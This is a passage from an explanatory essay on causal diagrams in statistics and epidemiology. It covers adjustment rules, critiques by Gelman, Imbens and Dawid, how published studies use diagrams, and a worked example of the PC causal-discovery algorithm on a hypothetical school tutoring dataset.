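| Light babies with the defect | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Light babies without it | 4,900 | 14,700 |
| Deaths among light babies | 449 of 6,900 (6.5%) | 694 of 16,700 (4.2%) |
| Deaths among other babies | 931 of 93,100 (1.0%) | 1,666 of 83,300 (2.0%) |
| All deaths | 1,380 (1.4%) | 2,360 (2.4%) |

In this example, smoking helps no baby, yet light babies do better if their mothers smoke. Among light babies, 29% of those born to non-smokers have the defect, compared with 12% of those born to smokers, because smoking has added thousands of babies who are light for a milder reason. The back-door rule does not allow adjusting for birthweight, because birthweight is a descendant of smoking. An analyst would get the right answer without adjusting for anything, because no arrow in this diagram points into smoking.

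The diagram shows that the reversal is possible, but not that it must happen. If the defect killed 5% instead of 20% of the babies who had it, 2.2% of non-smokers' light babies would die, compared with 2.4% of smokers', and the paradox would disappear. In a critique of causal diagrams, the epidemiologists Krieger and Davey Smith objected that someone still has to find out whether the bias exists and is large enough to produce the reversal. Daniel, De Stavola and Vansteelandt agree in *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* (2017), and point out that researchers did go on to calculate whether hidden causes of plausible strength could produce the observed figures. They also note that Krieger and Davey Smith's preferred explanation, a rare developmental accident much worse than smoking, is nearly the same as the one in the diagram.

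Some researchers remove the paradox in a competing way, by dividing deaths by the number of fetuses still in the womb at each week of pregnancy instead of by the number of babies born that week. The curves then no longer cross. *Towards a unified perinatal theory* attributes the crossing to how quickly the birth rate rises in early pregnancy. High-risk mothers have many more early births, and a larger share of those babies are otherwise healthy. This is much the same dilution as in the table, so the two explanations seem to differ more in how they calculate death rates than in the mechanism they propose.

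### When no adjustment will work

Suppose that ambitious parents do influence both Tutoring and Exam, and that the school has no record of their ambition. The path Tutoring ← Parents → Exam is then a back-door path that the analyst can't block, because without that record the analyst can't compare students whose parents are equally ambitious. If the diagram contains nothing else, the effect of Tutoring on Exam is not identifiable, meaning that the diagram and the data together don't determine it, however many students the school has.

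The range of effects that fit the data depends on how strong the parents' influence could be. A correlation of 0.17 between the noise in Tutoring and the noise in Exam halves the true effect without changing any correlation in the data. At a noise correlation of 0.33 the true effect is zero, and at −0.33 it is 0.60.

Learning this is useful mainly because it stops people from wasting effort. A larger sample would only give the school a more precise version of the wrong number. In *Can DAGs Do the Un-doable?*, Pearl (2018) answers a reader who hoped that diagrams could separate real causes from false ones using data alone. He writes that no method can do this, but that a diagram can show whether a given piece of causal information would be enough to answer the question, which is better than giving up.

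In the school example, one remedy is to measure the parents' ambition and adjust for it. Another is to use an *instrument*, something that changes Tutoring, affects Exam only through Tutoring, and shares no causes with Exam. For example, the school could raffle free tutoring places. If winners take 0.5 units more tutoring than losers and score 0.15 higher, each unit of tutoring raises the score by 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.30. This estimate doesn't require measuring the parents' ambition.

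A diagram can sometimes reveal a way around a hidden confounder that few people would think of. In an example of Pearl's that Imbens discusses, an unmeasured gene affects both smoking and lung cancer, and smoking causes cancer only by leaving tar in the lungs. An analyst can estimate the effect of smoking on tar, which nothing confounds, and then the effect of tar on cancer while adjusting for smoking, which blocks the path through the gene. Combining the two gives the effect of smoking on cancer. This approach, called the front-door criterion, relies on strong assumptions about which arrows are absent. The statistician David Freedman objected that the gene might affect tar directly, and that smoking might cause cancer without tar.

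### Testing the independence that the diagram implies

The rules so far take the diagram as given, but an analyst can also check part of it against the data, because missing arrows can imply conditional independences. The school diagram leaves out one arrow, so it implies one conditional independence, between Skill and Recommendation given Tutoring and Exam.

This requires the correlation between Skill and Recommendation to be 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.64, because Tutoring and Exam each affect Recommendation with a coefficient of 0.5. The correlation in the records is indeed 0.64. Suppose it were 0.70 instead, with the other five correlations unchanged. The *partial correlation* of Skill and Recommendation, which is their correlation after removing the part of each that Tutoring and Exam predict, would then be 0.19 instead of 0. In a sample of 200 students, chance alone produces a partial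 correlation beyond about ±0.14 only one time in twenty, so the analyst would probably conclude that something was wrong.

The test doesn't show what is wrong. The teacher might judge Skill directly, in which case the diagram should include the missing arrow. Exam and Recommendation might have a hidden common cause, such as a student's charm in an oral exam. Or the school may have recorded Tutoring inaccurately, so students with the same recorded hours didn't all have the same tutoring.

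Passing the test rules out some rival diagrams. Suppose a colleague believes that the teacher writes the letter before the exam and that a good letter encourages students to do better. The colleague's diagram reverses the arrow between Exam and Recommendation, which implies that Skill and Recommendation are independent when we control for Tutoring alone. Their partial correlation given Tutoring is 0.33, so that diagram is wrong.

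But passing the test is only weak support for the diagram as a whole, because the test misses the two errors that would distort the estimate most. Reversing the arrow between Skill and Tutoring doubles the estimated effect but leaves the implied independence the same. (Researchers call diagrams that imply the same independences Markov equivalent.) Adding the ambitious parents doesn't change the independence either, because the paths through them to Recommendation still pass through Tutoring or Exam and stay blocked when both are fixed.

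A diagram with an arrow between every pair of variables can't be tested in this way because, as Pearl points out, one can always choose the numbers on it to fit any dataset perfectly. If the school added an arrow from Skill to Recommendation, the diagram would fit any six correlations that four variables can have. Following the cautious advice to keep every doubtful arrow therefore makes the diagram less likely to be wrong, but leaves the analyst fewer ways to find out if it is.

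### Comparing a diagram with shuffled copies

Large diagrams can imply hundreds of independences, and a few tests of them will fail even if every arrow is right. *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons. Real systems have hidden common causes, and no test of conditional independence can guarantee its stated rate of false alarms without assumptions about the shape of the relations. The actual rate often grows as the analyst holds more variables fixed. A count of failures therefore means little unless the analyst knows how many to expect.

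Their solution is to compare the diagram with shuffled copies of itself. The analyst keeps the pattern of arrows, assigns the variable names to the positions at random, and counts how many of the implied independences the data contradict. After many shuffles, the analyst calculates the proportion of shuffled diagrams that have no more contradicted independences than the original. If that proportion is more than, say, 5%, the diagram counts as falsified. Otherwise it is "corroborated (but not verified)".

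Before that, the method checks whether the diagram is distinctive enough to test, and the school's diagram isn't. Four names can go into four positions in 24 ways, and 4 of these leave Skill and Recommendation as the unconnected pair. One shuffled diagram in six therefore implies the same independence as the real one, so passing the test would prove little.

Eulig and colleagues tried the method on three real datasets with diagrams that researchers broadly accept:

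| Dataset | Variables | Implied independences that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Signalling molecules in 853 human immune cells | 11 | 8% |
| Fuel consumption and other features of 398 car models | 6 | 50% |
| Response times in a cloud computing application, 432 records | 39 | 22% |

Anyone who expected only 5% of the tests to fail by chance would have rejected all three diagrams, but all three did significantly better than their shuffled copies. Eulig and colleagues also simulated experts who knew the correct arrows for some variables and guessed the rest. On the real datasets, the method falsified the diagrams of experts who knew the arrows for 80% of the variables or fewer.

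Eulig and colleagues concede that beating a random diagram sounds like a low standard, but they found that simulated experts and discovery algorithms often failed to meet it. Still, the car diagram passed even though half of its implied independences failed. It may be a good summary of what affects fuel consumption, but an analyst who wants to rely on one missing arrow should look at the test for that arrow, not the overall result.

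### Graphs of independence and graphs of causes

All these tests check a diagram as a summary of independences. In *Beware of the DAG!*, the statistician Philip Dawid (2010) warns against drawing causal conclusions from such a summary without explaining the step. An arrow in the same diagram can be part of a compact description of which variables carry information about which others, as in the networks that Pearl built in the 1980s before he gave the arrows a causal meaning. It can also be a claim about what happens when someone intervenes. Data from a system that nobody has disturbed bear on the first meaning. Dawid wants researchers to keep the formal causal language separate from their intuitive assumptions and to justify those assumptions explicitly.

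Dawid (2024), in *What Is a Causal Graph?*, recommends including interventions in the diagram. In the school example, this means adding a node for whether the school leaves Tutoring alone or sets it to some value, with an arrow from that node to Tutoring. Leaving out an arrow from the new node to Exam represents the assumption that, among students with the same Skill and the same Tutoring, the mark doesn't depend on whether they chose the tutoring or the school assigned it. The school could check this by assigning tutoring to some students.

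The extra node also distinguishes diagrams that look equivalent without it. Assigning more tutoring raises Skill if Tutoring builds Skill, but leaves Skill unchanged if Skill causes Tutoring.

In *Causation and decision*, a reply to an earlier article by Dawid, Pearl (2022) considers Dawid's framework compatible in many respects with ordinary causal diagrams. The warning still matters to anyone who takes a passed independence test as evidence that the arrows point the right way.

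### How much, and for whom

A diagram also doesn't show the size of any effect. This is the main point of the statistician Andrew Gelman's review of *The Book of Why* (2018), in which Pearl and the science writer Dana Mackenzie present causal diagrams to the public. Gelman calls the diagrams "if-then" statements, not "how much" statements. He doubts that any effect is exactly zero, so in his view leaving out an arrow is a quantitative judgement that the effect is small enough to ignore, and nobody works with a purely qualitative model. He agrees with Pearl and Mackenzie that statistics courses spend too little time on where assumptions come from.

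The diagram does not show interactions. Suppose tutoring raises the marks of the weaker half of students by 0.5 and those of the stronger half by 0.1. The average effect is still 0.30 and the diagram has the same five arrows, but a school that could afford to tutor only half its students would want to know which half gains more.

Effect sizes also determine which biases are worth worrying about. Suppose that, in a simplified linear version of the warm-up example, warming up does nothing and each of the four arrows on the path opened by adjusting for previous injury has a coefficient of 0.5. The adjustment then creates a false effect of −0.07. Failing to adjust for Skill in the school example creates an error of 0.30. The back-door rule rejects both analyses, regardless of the size of the error.

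The same is true of measurement error. In his 2019 post *Causal inference*, Gelman criticises guidance for medical authors that uses the example of exercise and lung cancer and says that controlling for smoking closes the back-door path. He objects that smoking has such a large effect on lung cancer that a small error in measuring it could swamp any effect of exercise. In the school example, if a fifth of the variation in the Skill test were random error, adjusting for the test score would give 0.38 instead of 0.30. A careful diagram can show this problem by giving true Skill and the test score separate nodes, which leaves the back-door path visibly open, but it won't show how large the resulting error is.

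Gelman (2025) goes further in *When thinking about causal inference, mechanistic or process models are important*, arguing that even a correct causal effect is rarely useful without a model of how it comes about. He says that effects are usually small and hard to measure precisely without such a model, and that people want to apply the result elsewhere, know how it varies, and understand it. His example of a better model is a set of pharmacology equations that track a drug's concentration as it moves between parts of the body. He is mainly criticizing "black-box" studies that estimate one number, and he agrees with Elias Bareinboim, a computer scientist who works with causal diagrams, that mechanisms matter. But an arrow from Tutoring to Exam is also a black box, because it doesn't show whether tutoring works through extra practice. If it does, tutoring may do little at a school where students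 already practise a lot.

Pearl (2019), in *More on Gelman's views of causal inference*, replies that an analyst has to settle which quantity in the data equals the effect before estimating it, and that statistical modelling cannot settle this. As a challenge, he asks for the effect of Education on Salary in the diagram Education → Skill → Salary, where Salary depends only on Skill. No arrow points into Education, so the analyst should adjust for nothing. Including Skill in the regression would give an estimate of zero, as adjusting for the third variable did in Sharma and colleagues' simulation.

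Gelman replied that he agrees causal inference needs both causal assumptions and models of the data, and that he and Pearl work on different problems. Pearl accepted this division of labour. Pearl is right about the order, but as Gelman says, the work isn't finished once the diagram has been used.

### Defending the missing arrows

Imbens recommends Pearl's books and thinks that diagrams often state assumptions more clearly than the older notation of econometrics. His more practical complaint is that the models in those books are, in Pearl's own phrase, toy models. Economists quickly adopted other new methods that came with detailed applications, and Imbens found no comparable applications for diagrams.

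Imbens also thinks the diagram hides the hardest part of the work, which is justifying the arrows left out. One of Pearl's best-known examples is about how fumigating soil affects crop yield when eelworms, and the birds that feed on them, are also involved. Pearl's rules show how to find the effect even though nobody counted the birds. Imbens adds two arrows, because birds may eat seeds and so affect the yield directly, and fumigation may change the birds' food supply. He says it is easy to argue that an arrow belongs in the diagram and hard to convince an audience that one doesn't, particularly in social science, where people react to so many things. He thinks working out afterwards whether the effect is identifiable is much easier.

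Some of what economists know can't go into a diagram. Suppose that, in the raffle for tutoring places, tutoring helps some students more than others. The diagram then no longer identifies the average effect. An economist would add the assumption that winning a place never makes anyone take less tutoring, which can't be expressed by including or omitting an arrow. The economist could then estimate the average effect among the students whose tutoring the raffle changed.

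Imbens's point about missing arrows applies to every analysis of non-randomised data. An economist who regresses crop yield on fumigation and a few other variables assumes just as much about the birds, but doesn't have to mention them. Daniel and colleagues give a similar answer to epidemiologists who say that diagrams replace hard thinking. They argue that the diagram is the result of that thinking, and that its rules only help with the next step.

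The complaint about applications is harder to answer. The birth-weight paradox is a real puzzle, but the diagram explained a misleading comparison and didn't produce a new estimate that anybody could check. A study would persuade a sceptical economist if its diagram led to a different estimate from the usual method and a later randomised trial supported the diagram's estimate.

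## Showing the diagram to others

Few readers can check a study's estimate against a randomised trial, so most have to judge whether its assumptions are believable. The usual ways of reporting a study make those assumptions hard to find. Suppose one analyst regresses Exam on Tutoring and Skill and publishes a table with coefficients of 0.30 and 0.50. Another uses Recommendation instead of Skill and publishes −0.11 for Tutoring and 0.89 for Recommendation. To see that the second table is wrong about tutoring, a reader has to know that the recommendation letter comes after the exam and partly reflects the tutoring. A diagram beside each table would show these relationships.

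Even the first table is easy to misread, because its two coefficients look alike. The 0.30 is the whole effect of Tutoring on Exam, but the 0.50 is only part of the effect of Skill. Skill also raises the mark by leading students to take more tutoring, which adds 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, so its whole effect is 0.68. On the diagram, the arrow from Skill to Tutoring shows this second route. Epidemiologists use the term "Table 2 fallacy" for the mistake of reading every coefficient in a regression as a meaningful causal effect. Tennant, Murray and colleagues (2020), in *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders*, give it as an example of what goes wrong when researchers adjust for variables without considering the role of each.

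Prose makes omitted variables harder to notice. A paper that reports "we adjusted for prior ability" names a variable its authors thought mattered, but not the ones they dismissed or never thought of. Readers can look for these gaps in a diagram. A critic of the school diagram can point out that it leaves out parents' ambition and say which two arrows that variable would need. The analyst can then work out how strong those arrows would have to be to change the answer.

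### Locating a disagreement

*Communicating causality* (Swanson, 2015) describes two investigators who dispute a study's conclusions. If both "speak DAG", they may find that they had different diagrams in mind and that each analysis makes sense under its own diagram. They might then collect data to decide between the diagrams. *Let's DAG in* (Borger and Ramesh, 2025) makes a similar point about peer review. With a diagram, a reviewer can tell whether the authors made a statistical mistake or assumed something the reviewer doubts.

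One of their examples concerns animals that help others to raise young. In the Seychelles warbler, whose territories are roughly fixed in size, a better territory supports more helpers. In some cichlid fish, helpers enlarge the territory, so the arrow runs the other way. Biologists have asked whether having helpers protects a family in harsh conditions. That is plausible for the fish, whose helpers can secure more food, but less so for the warblers, whose helpers eat food that the young need. Two biologists who disagree about this could each be right about a different species without noticing it.

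Words are a poor substitute for the diagram because people turn the same words into different diagrams. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) reports a test of this from a 2024 study by Andre and colleagues. Respondents explained in full sentences why inflation had risen, and two research assistants independently turned each answer into a diagram. When one assistant drew a link between two factors, the other did too 77% of the time, but they drew identical diagrams only 51% of the time. When one assistant's diagram contained an indirect effect, the other's matched it only 21% of the time.

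Indirect effects cause trouble because a sentence like "Energy got expensive, shops ran out of goods and prices went up" could describe a chain or two separate causes. The difference matters to anyone who wants to act on the explanation, because in a pure chain, keeping the shops stocked would stop energy costs from raising prices.

Asking people to draw the diagram themselves removes the need for a coder but doesn't guarantee that the drawing shows what they believe. Ambuehl and Huang let people interact with a system of three yes-or-no variables for 100 rounds, then asked them to draw how the variables affected one another and to state the probabilities they expected after various interventions. They report that the stated probabilities predicted people's choices well, but the drawings predicted neither the choices nor the stated probabilities.

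### What published diagrams show

Tennant and colleagues reviewed 234 health papers from 1999 to 2017 that reported using causal diagrams. Only 62% made a diagram available, and 21% stated which causal effect they were trying to estimate. A typical diagram had 12 variables and 29 arrows. Twelve variables make 66 pairs, so anyone who draws such a diagram assumes that 37 direct effects are exactly zero. Only 6% of the available diagrams came with a citation for any arrow, and no paper reported testing its diagram against its data.

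More recent papers in better-known journals do little better. *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals* covers 66 studies with 72 diagrams from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and *The BMJ*. Of these diagrams, 70% had no stated justification for their arrows, and only 36% came with a statement that the researchers had drawn them at the design stage. For the rest, readers can't tell whether the diagram guided the analysis or was drawn afterwards.

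In 54% of cases, the analysis departed from the diagram. Of the 19 analyses that left out a confounder shown in the diagram, 15 did so because of missing data. That is a good excuse, and the diagram still showed readers what the study couldn't adjust for. The 23 analyses that adjusted for extra variables are harder to excuse. In 16 of these, the diagram did not show the extra variables as confounders. The review didn't examine how much the departures changed the estimates. Some additions do no harm, while others make a correct estimate wrong, as adding Recommendation does in the school example.

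The two reviews count justifications for the arrows researchers drew. Tennant and colleagues say that these arrows arguably don't need supporting citations, and that researchers should instead defend the arrows they leave out. A paper could therefore cite a source for every arrow it draws and still give readers no reason to believe its estimate.

Causal diagrams are still rare in some fields. Borger and Ramesh went through 245 articles in two behavioural ecology journals and found one diagram. Some of the articles were theoretical and did not need one. The others mostly included variables "to control for them" without explaining why, or cited "biological relevance", but a collider can be as biologically relevant as a confounder.

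### Many teams, one dataset

Borger and Ramesh support their case with a project in which 174 teams analysed the same two datasets. The estimates varied widely, and some teams found effects in opposite directions. A main reason was that the teams put different variables into their models. Borger and Ramesh argue that if each team had drawn a diagram first, the discussion could have moved on to why their assumptions differed.

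*Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease* (Kowall, Ahrenfeldt and colleagues, 2025) provides a partial check of this argument. Sixteen groups, mostly from German universities and institutes, used the same European survey to study whether marital status influences heart disease and stroke. Their estimates of relative risk for people who had never married, compared with married people living with their partner, ranged from 0.72 (lower risk) to 1.31 (higher risk). The groups used 14 different sets of adjustment variables. Eight gave no reason for their choice, and one reported relying on gut feeling. Three groups drew diagrams, which also varied considerably.

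Three groups are too few to show much, and Borger and Ramesh don't promise that diagrams will make people agree. A more awkward finding is that the choice of adjustment variables accounted for little of the spread in estimates. When one team ran every group's set of variables through the same analysis, the estimates ranged only from 1.10 to 1.16. The study design mattered far more. With the same three adjustment variables, following people who were healthy at the start gave 1.10, while comparing everyone at a single point in time gave 0.76.

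A diagram with a date on every variable might have revealed this error, though one used only to pick confounders would not have. The comparison at a single point in time relates people's current marital status to heart attacks that had already happened.

### Do diagrams help people decide?

Doctors, public agencies and financial advisers also give causal information to people outside research, hoping it will help them choose better. Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020) tested whether it does in four online experiments, reported in *How causal information affects decisions*.

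In the first experiment, 1,718 people advised Jane, a new college student who wants to avoid gaining weight without giving up her friends or her study time. They could tell her to take a half-hour walk every weekend, keep a healthy diet, avoid her friends or watch less television. The researchers counted diet as correct because it was the most direct cause of weight. Some participants saw only the question, some also read a text about the causes of weight, and others saw the same information as a diagram. The share of correct answers fell from 88.8% with no information to 82.7% with the text and 80.1% with the diagram. The share who told Jane to avoid her friends rose from 0.9% with no information to 4.4% with the diagram.

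The second experiment was about Bob, who has type 2 diabetes and is meeting friends for hamburgers. The best advice was to order a salad and suggest a bike ride, which acts on two causes. Among people without diabetes, 69.9% chose it unaided and 86.6% chose it with a diagram. Among people with type 2 diabetes, 8 of 13 chose it unaided and 5 of 10 with the diagram, but these groups are too small to show that the diagram made their choices worse.

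A third experiment repeated both questions with new participants and found the same pattern, this time in people's confidence too. With a diagram, the share who felt very confident fell from 82.6% to 69.5% on the weight question. On the diabetes question, it rose from 41.7% to 68.8% among people without experience of the disease.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that people can read diagrams but struggle to combine them with what they already believe. The fourth experiment supports this. People with a diagram correctly answered 81.0% of questions about invented systems, such as aliens who plant thoughts in each other's minds, but only 65.2% of questions about retirement savings and diabetes. The questions about real topics may have been harder, though. People did better with diagrams than with text when several causes acted on several effects (81.1% against 69.4%), but worse on a simple chain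 (70.2% against 78.6%).

A follow-up, *Causal information changes how we reason* (2025), asked 337 people to explain their choices. Accuracy was again highest with no information, at 61.6%, compared with 53.5% with text and 50.1% with a diagram. In their explanations, people added many assumptions of their own. One participant rejected the healthy diet because it was the hardest option to keep up, while another chose it because it was one of the easier ones. People did best when they relied entirely on their own knowledge or entirely on the information, and had trouble when the two partly matched. The follow-up also cites earlier work in which information targeted narrowly at the choice improved decisions and extra information made them worse. Highlighting the relevant paths in a large diagram worked about as well as showing only those paths.

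These results have limits. The researchers decided which answers were correct, participants faced no consequences for their choices, and nearly 89% of answers to the weight question were right unaided, which left little room for improvement. The experiments also tested whether a diagram helps people choose an action, not whether it helps a critic find a bad assumption. A single arrow from Tutoring to Exam, labelled with the size of the effect, may be best for a parent deciding whether to pay for tutoring, but a reviewer also needs to see Skill, the letter and the parents.

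### Readers who don't know the rules

Swanson points out that many epidemiologists are not fluent in causal diagrams, and that few of the clinicians and policy-makers they work with are even familiar with them. A newcomer is likely to read an arrow as "this matters" and a missing arrow as "nobody looked at this", when an arrow only allows for a direct effect and a missing arrow rules one out. Ambuehl and colleagues say it is unclear whether even people who draw the diagrams themselves understand this. In experiments on learning chains of causes, people also often believed in a direct link from the first variable to the last. Someone who thinks this way would add an arrow from Skill to Recommendation where the diagram has none.

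Experts can misread each other's diagrams too. One of Swanson's examples is chance differences between groups. If the school raffles tutoring places among twenty students, the winners may happen to be more skilled than the losers. The diagram correctly has no arrow from Skill to the raffle, but a reader who concludes that the two groups have equal Skill will trust the comparison too much.

Large diagrams are also hard to read. When Tennant and colleagues first extracted their data, they miscounted the variables or arrows in 39% of the diagrams. After adjusting for size, the rate was 30% for diagrams whose arrows all ran from left to right or top to bottom, and 41% for those with no consistent direction. Tennant and colleagues are specialists in causal diagrams, so a busy clinician is unlikely to notice a missing arrow.

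Swanson suggests that epidemiologists learn more than one formal language for causes, which would help them but not the clinicians. It would be simpler to explain the assumptions behind the important gaps in words below the diagram. For the school, one sentence would be enough: "We assume that nothing except Skill affects both how much tutoring students take and how well they do in the exam." A head teacher who has never seen a causal diagram could understand that assumption and dispute it.

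### Decoration and persuasion

A diagram can also make readers more confident in a study than they should be. Swanson's example is the standard diagram for an instrument, which many studies copy from textbooks. For the tutoring raffle, it would show the raffle affecting Tutoring, Tutoring affecting Exam, and a hidden cause affecting both Tutoring and Exam. The school could print this diagram without asking whether losing the raffle discourages students, which would give the raffle its own arrow to Exam. The school could also analyse only the students who took some tutoring, and the diagram wouldn't show this. Tutoring depends on both the raffle and the parents' ambition, so selecting students this way would make the winners and losers differ in ambition and spoil the comparison.

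Someone who wants a particular answer can also draw a diagram that produces it. A tutoring company could reverse the arrow between Skill and Tutoring in the school diagram, which would double the estimated effect. Publishing the diagram would still be better than publishing the estimate alone, because a teacher could see the arrow and object to it.

True facts can also persuade people of false causal claims. Ambuehl and colleagues describe a theoretical model by Burkovskaya and Starkov in which a worker believes that a high salary leads people to get more education. IQ, which the worker hasn't thought of, actually raises both. Somebody then correctly points out that work experience is associated with salary but not with education. If salary caused education, experience would be associated with education too, so the worker concludes, again wrongly, that education raises salary. The model implies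 that it is often easier to convince people that a causal link exists than that it doesn't, because one or two well-chosen facts may be enough to convince them of a link, while ruling one out means revealing every common cause.

Nobody has yet shown that people respond to such facts in this way. They might instead look for the missing variable. Some evidence suggests that people can resist bad diagrams. Ambuehl and Thysen showed people pairs of four-variable models, in words and as diagrams, and let them look up correlations before choosing which model's investment advice to follow. Three-fifths consistently rejected models that the data contradicted, and tripling the stakes didn't raise that share. But checking correlations would not expose the tutoring company's diagram, which fits the school's records as well as the true one does.

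## Asking an algorithm for the graph

The tutoring company's diagram and the true one imply the same six correlations, so no algorithm can choose between them from those correlations alone. An algorithm can still find every diagram that fits the records and discard the rest. There are 25 possible DAGs for three variables, 543 for four, 29,281 for five and about four billion billion for ten. A teacher who draws one diagram of the school's four variables leaves out 542 others, most of which the teacher never considered.

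### What the algorithms assume

To infer a diagram from data, an algorithm needs assumptions that link the two. The first is the *Markov condition*. It means that once a variable's direct causes are known, the variable is independent of everything it doesn't affect. With this condition, we can work out which independences a diagram implies, such as that Skill and Recommendation are independent given Tutoring and Exam.

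An algorithm can reason from independences in the data back to the diagram if it assumes *faithfulness*, meaning that the data contain no independences beyond those the diagram implies. This assumption would fail, for example, if the school gave tutoring mainly to weak students and the coefficient of Skill on Tutoring were −0.6 instead of 0.6. The direct effect of Tutoring on Exam would still be 0.30, but the back-door path through Skill would contribute −0.30. Tutoring and Exam would then be uncorrelated although tutoring works, and an algorithm that assumes faithfulness would conclude that neither directly causes the other.

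The third assumption is *causal sufficiency*, which means that no unmeasured variable causes two or more of the measured ones. The example of the ambitious parents would violate it. What these assumptions imply is a separate question from whether real data meet them.

Even when all three hold, several DAGs can imply the same independences, and these form a *Markov equivalence class*. Two DAGs belong to the same class if they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders between unlinked variables. The 543 DAGs on four variables fall into 185 classes.

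Graphs in the same equivalence class can imply different effects for the same intervention. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) gives the example of a chain X → Y → W, in which the effect of X on W is the product of the two coefficients. The reversed chain X ← Y ← W and the fork X ← Y → W imply the same single independence, between X and W given Y, but in both of them changing X does nothing to W.

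### The PC algorithm on the school's records

The best-known discovery algorithm is PC, which Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour published in 1991 and which carries their first initials. It relies on the three assumptions above, on the absence of loops and on correct tests of independence. It works like this:

1. Link every pair of variables with a plain line.
2. Test each pair for independence, and delete the link if the two are independent.
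3. Repeat the tests on the remaining links while holding one other variable fixed, then two, and so on. Choose these variables only from those still linked to one of the pair. Whenever a link goes, record which variables were held fixed at the time.
4. Look at every triple A − B − C in which A and C have no link. If B was not among the variables that made A and C independent, B must be a collider, so draw A → B ← C.
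5. Direct any other line that has only one possible direction. If A → B − C and A and C have no link, the last line must be B → C, because otherwise B would be a collider that step 4 should have found. A line also gets a direction if the opposite one would create a loop.

Restricting the tests to linked variables saves much computation when each variable has few direct connections. Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019) say in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* that the search is practical for such sparse graphs with up to tens of thousands of variables or more.

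Suppose first that the school has unlimited data, so that every test is correct. PC starts with six links and runs 24 tests:

| Held fixed | Tests | Weakest association found |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 6 | 0.60 (two pairs) |
| one variable | 12 | −0.11 (Tutoring and Exam, given Recommendation) |
| two variables | 6 | 0 (Skill and Recommendation, given Tutoring and Exam) |

Only the last row contains an independence, so PC correctly deletes the link between Skill and Recommendation and keeps the other five. It then looks for colliders in the two triples whose ends are unlinked, Skill − Tutoring − Recommendation and Skill − Exam − Recommendation. Both middle variables were held fixed when Skill and Recommendation became independent, so neither is a collider. Step 5 then has no arrow to start from, and PC returns five links without arrows.

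Ten diagrams fit these lines without creating a loop or a new collider. To find the effect of Tutoring on Exam in each, an analyst adjusts for whatever directly causes Tutoring in that diagram. The results include three of the four regression coefficients that the school's data gave earlier:

| Diagrams | Number | Effect of Tutoring on Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing causes Tutoring | 3 | 0.60 |
| Skill causes Tutoring, which affects Exam | 1 | 0.30 |
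| Recommendation causes Tutoring, which affects Exam | 1 | −0.11 |
| Exam affects Tutoring | 5 | 0 |

The true diagram is in the second row. With unlimited data, PC rules out 533 of the 543 diagrams but doesn't determine whether tutoring helps, harms or does nothing.

A little outside knowledge resolves this. If the analyst tells the program that Skill came first, two diagrams remain, with effects of 0.30 and 0. If the analyst gives the full order (Skill, Tutoring, Exam, Recommendation), only the true diagram remains. Someone who knew this order could also have drawn the five arrows without running PC. The algorithm contributes the evidence that Skill has no direct effect on Recommendation.

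An ambiguous output can still help researchers choose what to investigate. Glymour and colleagues describe a study of which genes affect when the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana* flowers. The researchers had measurements of 21,326 genes in only 47 samples. They ran PC on random halves of the data, calculated each gene's effect in every diagram that PC did not rule out, and ranked the genes by the smallest of these effects. Five of the top 25 genes were already known to influence flowering time. Of the other 20, the researchers could test nine using mutant plants, and four of those nine affected flowering time. Tutoring would rank at the bottom of such a list, because its smallest possible effect is zero.

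### When PC finds every arrow

PC does much better when the system contains a collider whose causes are unlinked. The blog post *Bayesian Networks Aren't Necessarily Causal* gives an example with four yes-or-no variables: rain, a sprinkler, a wet pavement and a slippery pavement. Rain and the sprinkler are independent, each can wet the pavement, and only a wet pavement becomes slippery.

PC again starts with six links. Rain and the sprinkler are independent with nothing held fixed, so PC removes the link between them. Holding wetness fixed makes slipperiness independent of both rain and the sprinkler, which removes two more links. The three remaining links connect wetness to each of the other variables. Because rain and the sprinkler are independent without holding wetness fixed, wetness is a collider, and PC draws an arrow to it from each of them. The link between wetness and slipperiness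 must then point to slipperiness. Otherwise wetness would also be a collider between rain and slipperiness, which the earlier independence result rules out. PC has recovered every arrow without using background knowledge about what causes what.

The post also shows why faithfulness matters. It builds a second network by considering the variables in an unhelpful order, starting with wetness. In this network, wetness causes rain and the sprinkler, and the sprinkler causes rain. It gives exactly the same probabilities as the first network, so passive observation alone cannot distinguish them. But it predicts that covering the pavement with a tarpaulin would change the chance of rain. PC rejects the second network because it links rain to the sprinkler, although the two are independent in the data. They could be independent in that network only if two influences cancelled exactly, which faithfulness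 rules out.

The same pattern appears in a small real dataset. Huber, in *An Introduction to Causal Discovery*, runs PC on data from an experiment in which researchers randomly gave some Bulgarian students a leaflet about the effects of coffee production. The data have three variables: whether the student received the leaflet, the education of the student's mother, and the student's awareness of the waste that coffee creates. PC finds that the leaflet and the mother's education are independent and that both affect awareness. Its input did not include the fact that the leaflet was randomly assigned.

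### How one wrong test spreads

Tests on finite data can miss weak associations, and in the school example the weakest association is also the one that does the most damage if missed. Given Recommendation, the partial correlation of Tutoring and Exam is only −0.11, because the true effect of tutoring nearly cancels the negative association created by holding a collider fixed. With 300 students and normally distributed data, a test at the 5% level treats two variables as independent unless their estimated partial correlation is beyond about ±0.113. The true value is just inside that range, so the test misses the association about half the time.

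When it does, PC deletes the link between Tutoring and Exam, records Recommendation as the variable that separated them, and never tests that pair again. It still deletes the link between Skill and Recommendation, and then looks for colliders. Skill is now linked to both Tutoring and Exam, which have no link to each other. PC did not hold Skill fixed in the test that separated them, so it draws Tutoring → Skill ← Exam. This makes this term's tutoring and the June exam causes of a skill that the school measured before either.

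The two lines to Recommendation stay undirected, so three diagrams fit the output. In one of them, Tutoring affects Exam only by improving the teacher's letter, with an effect of 0.64. In the other two, Tutoring has no effect on Exam. The true effect of 0.30 is no longer among the possibilities.

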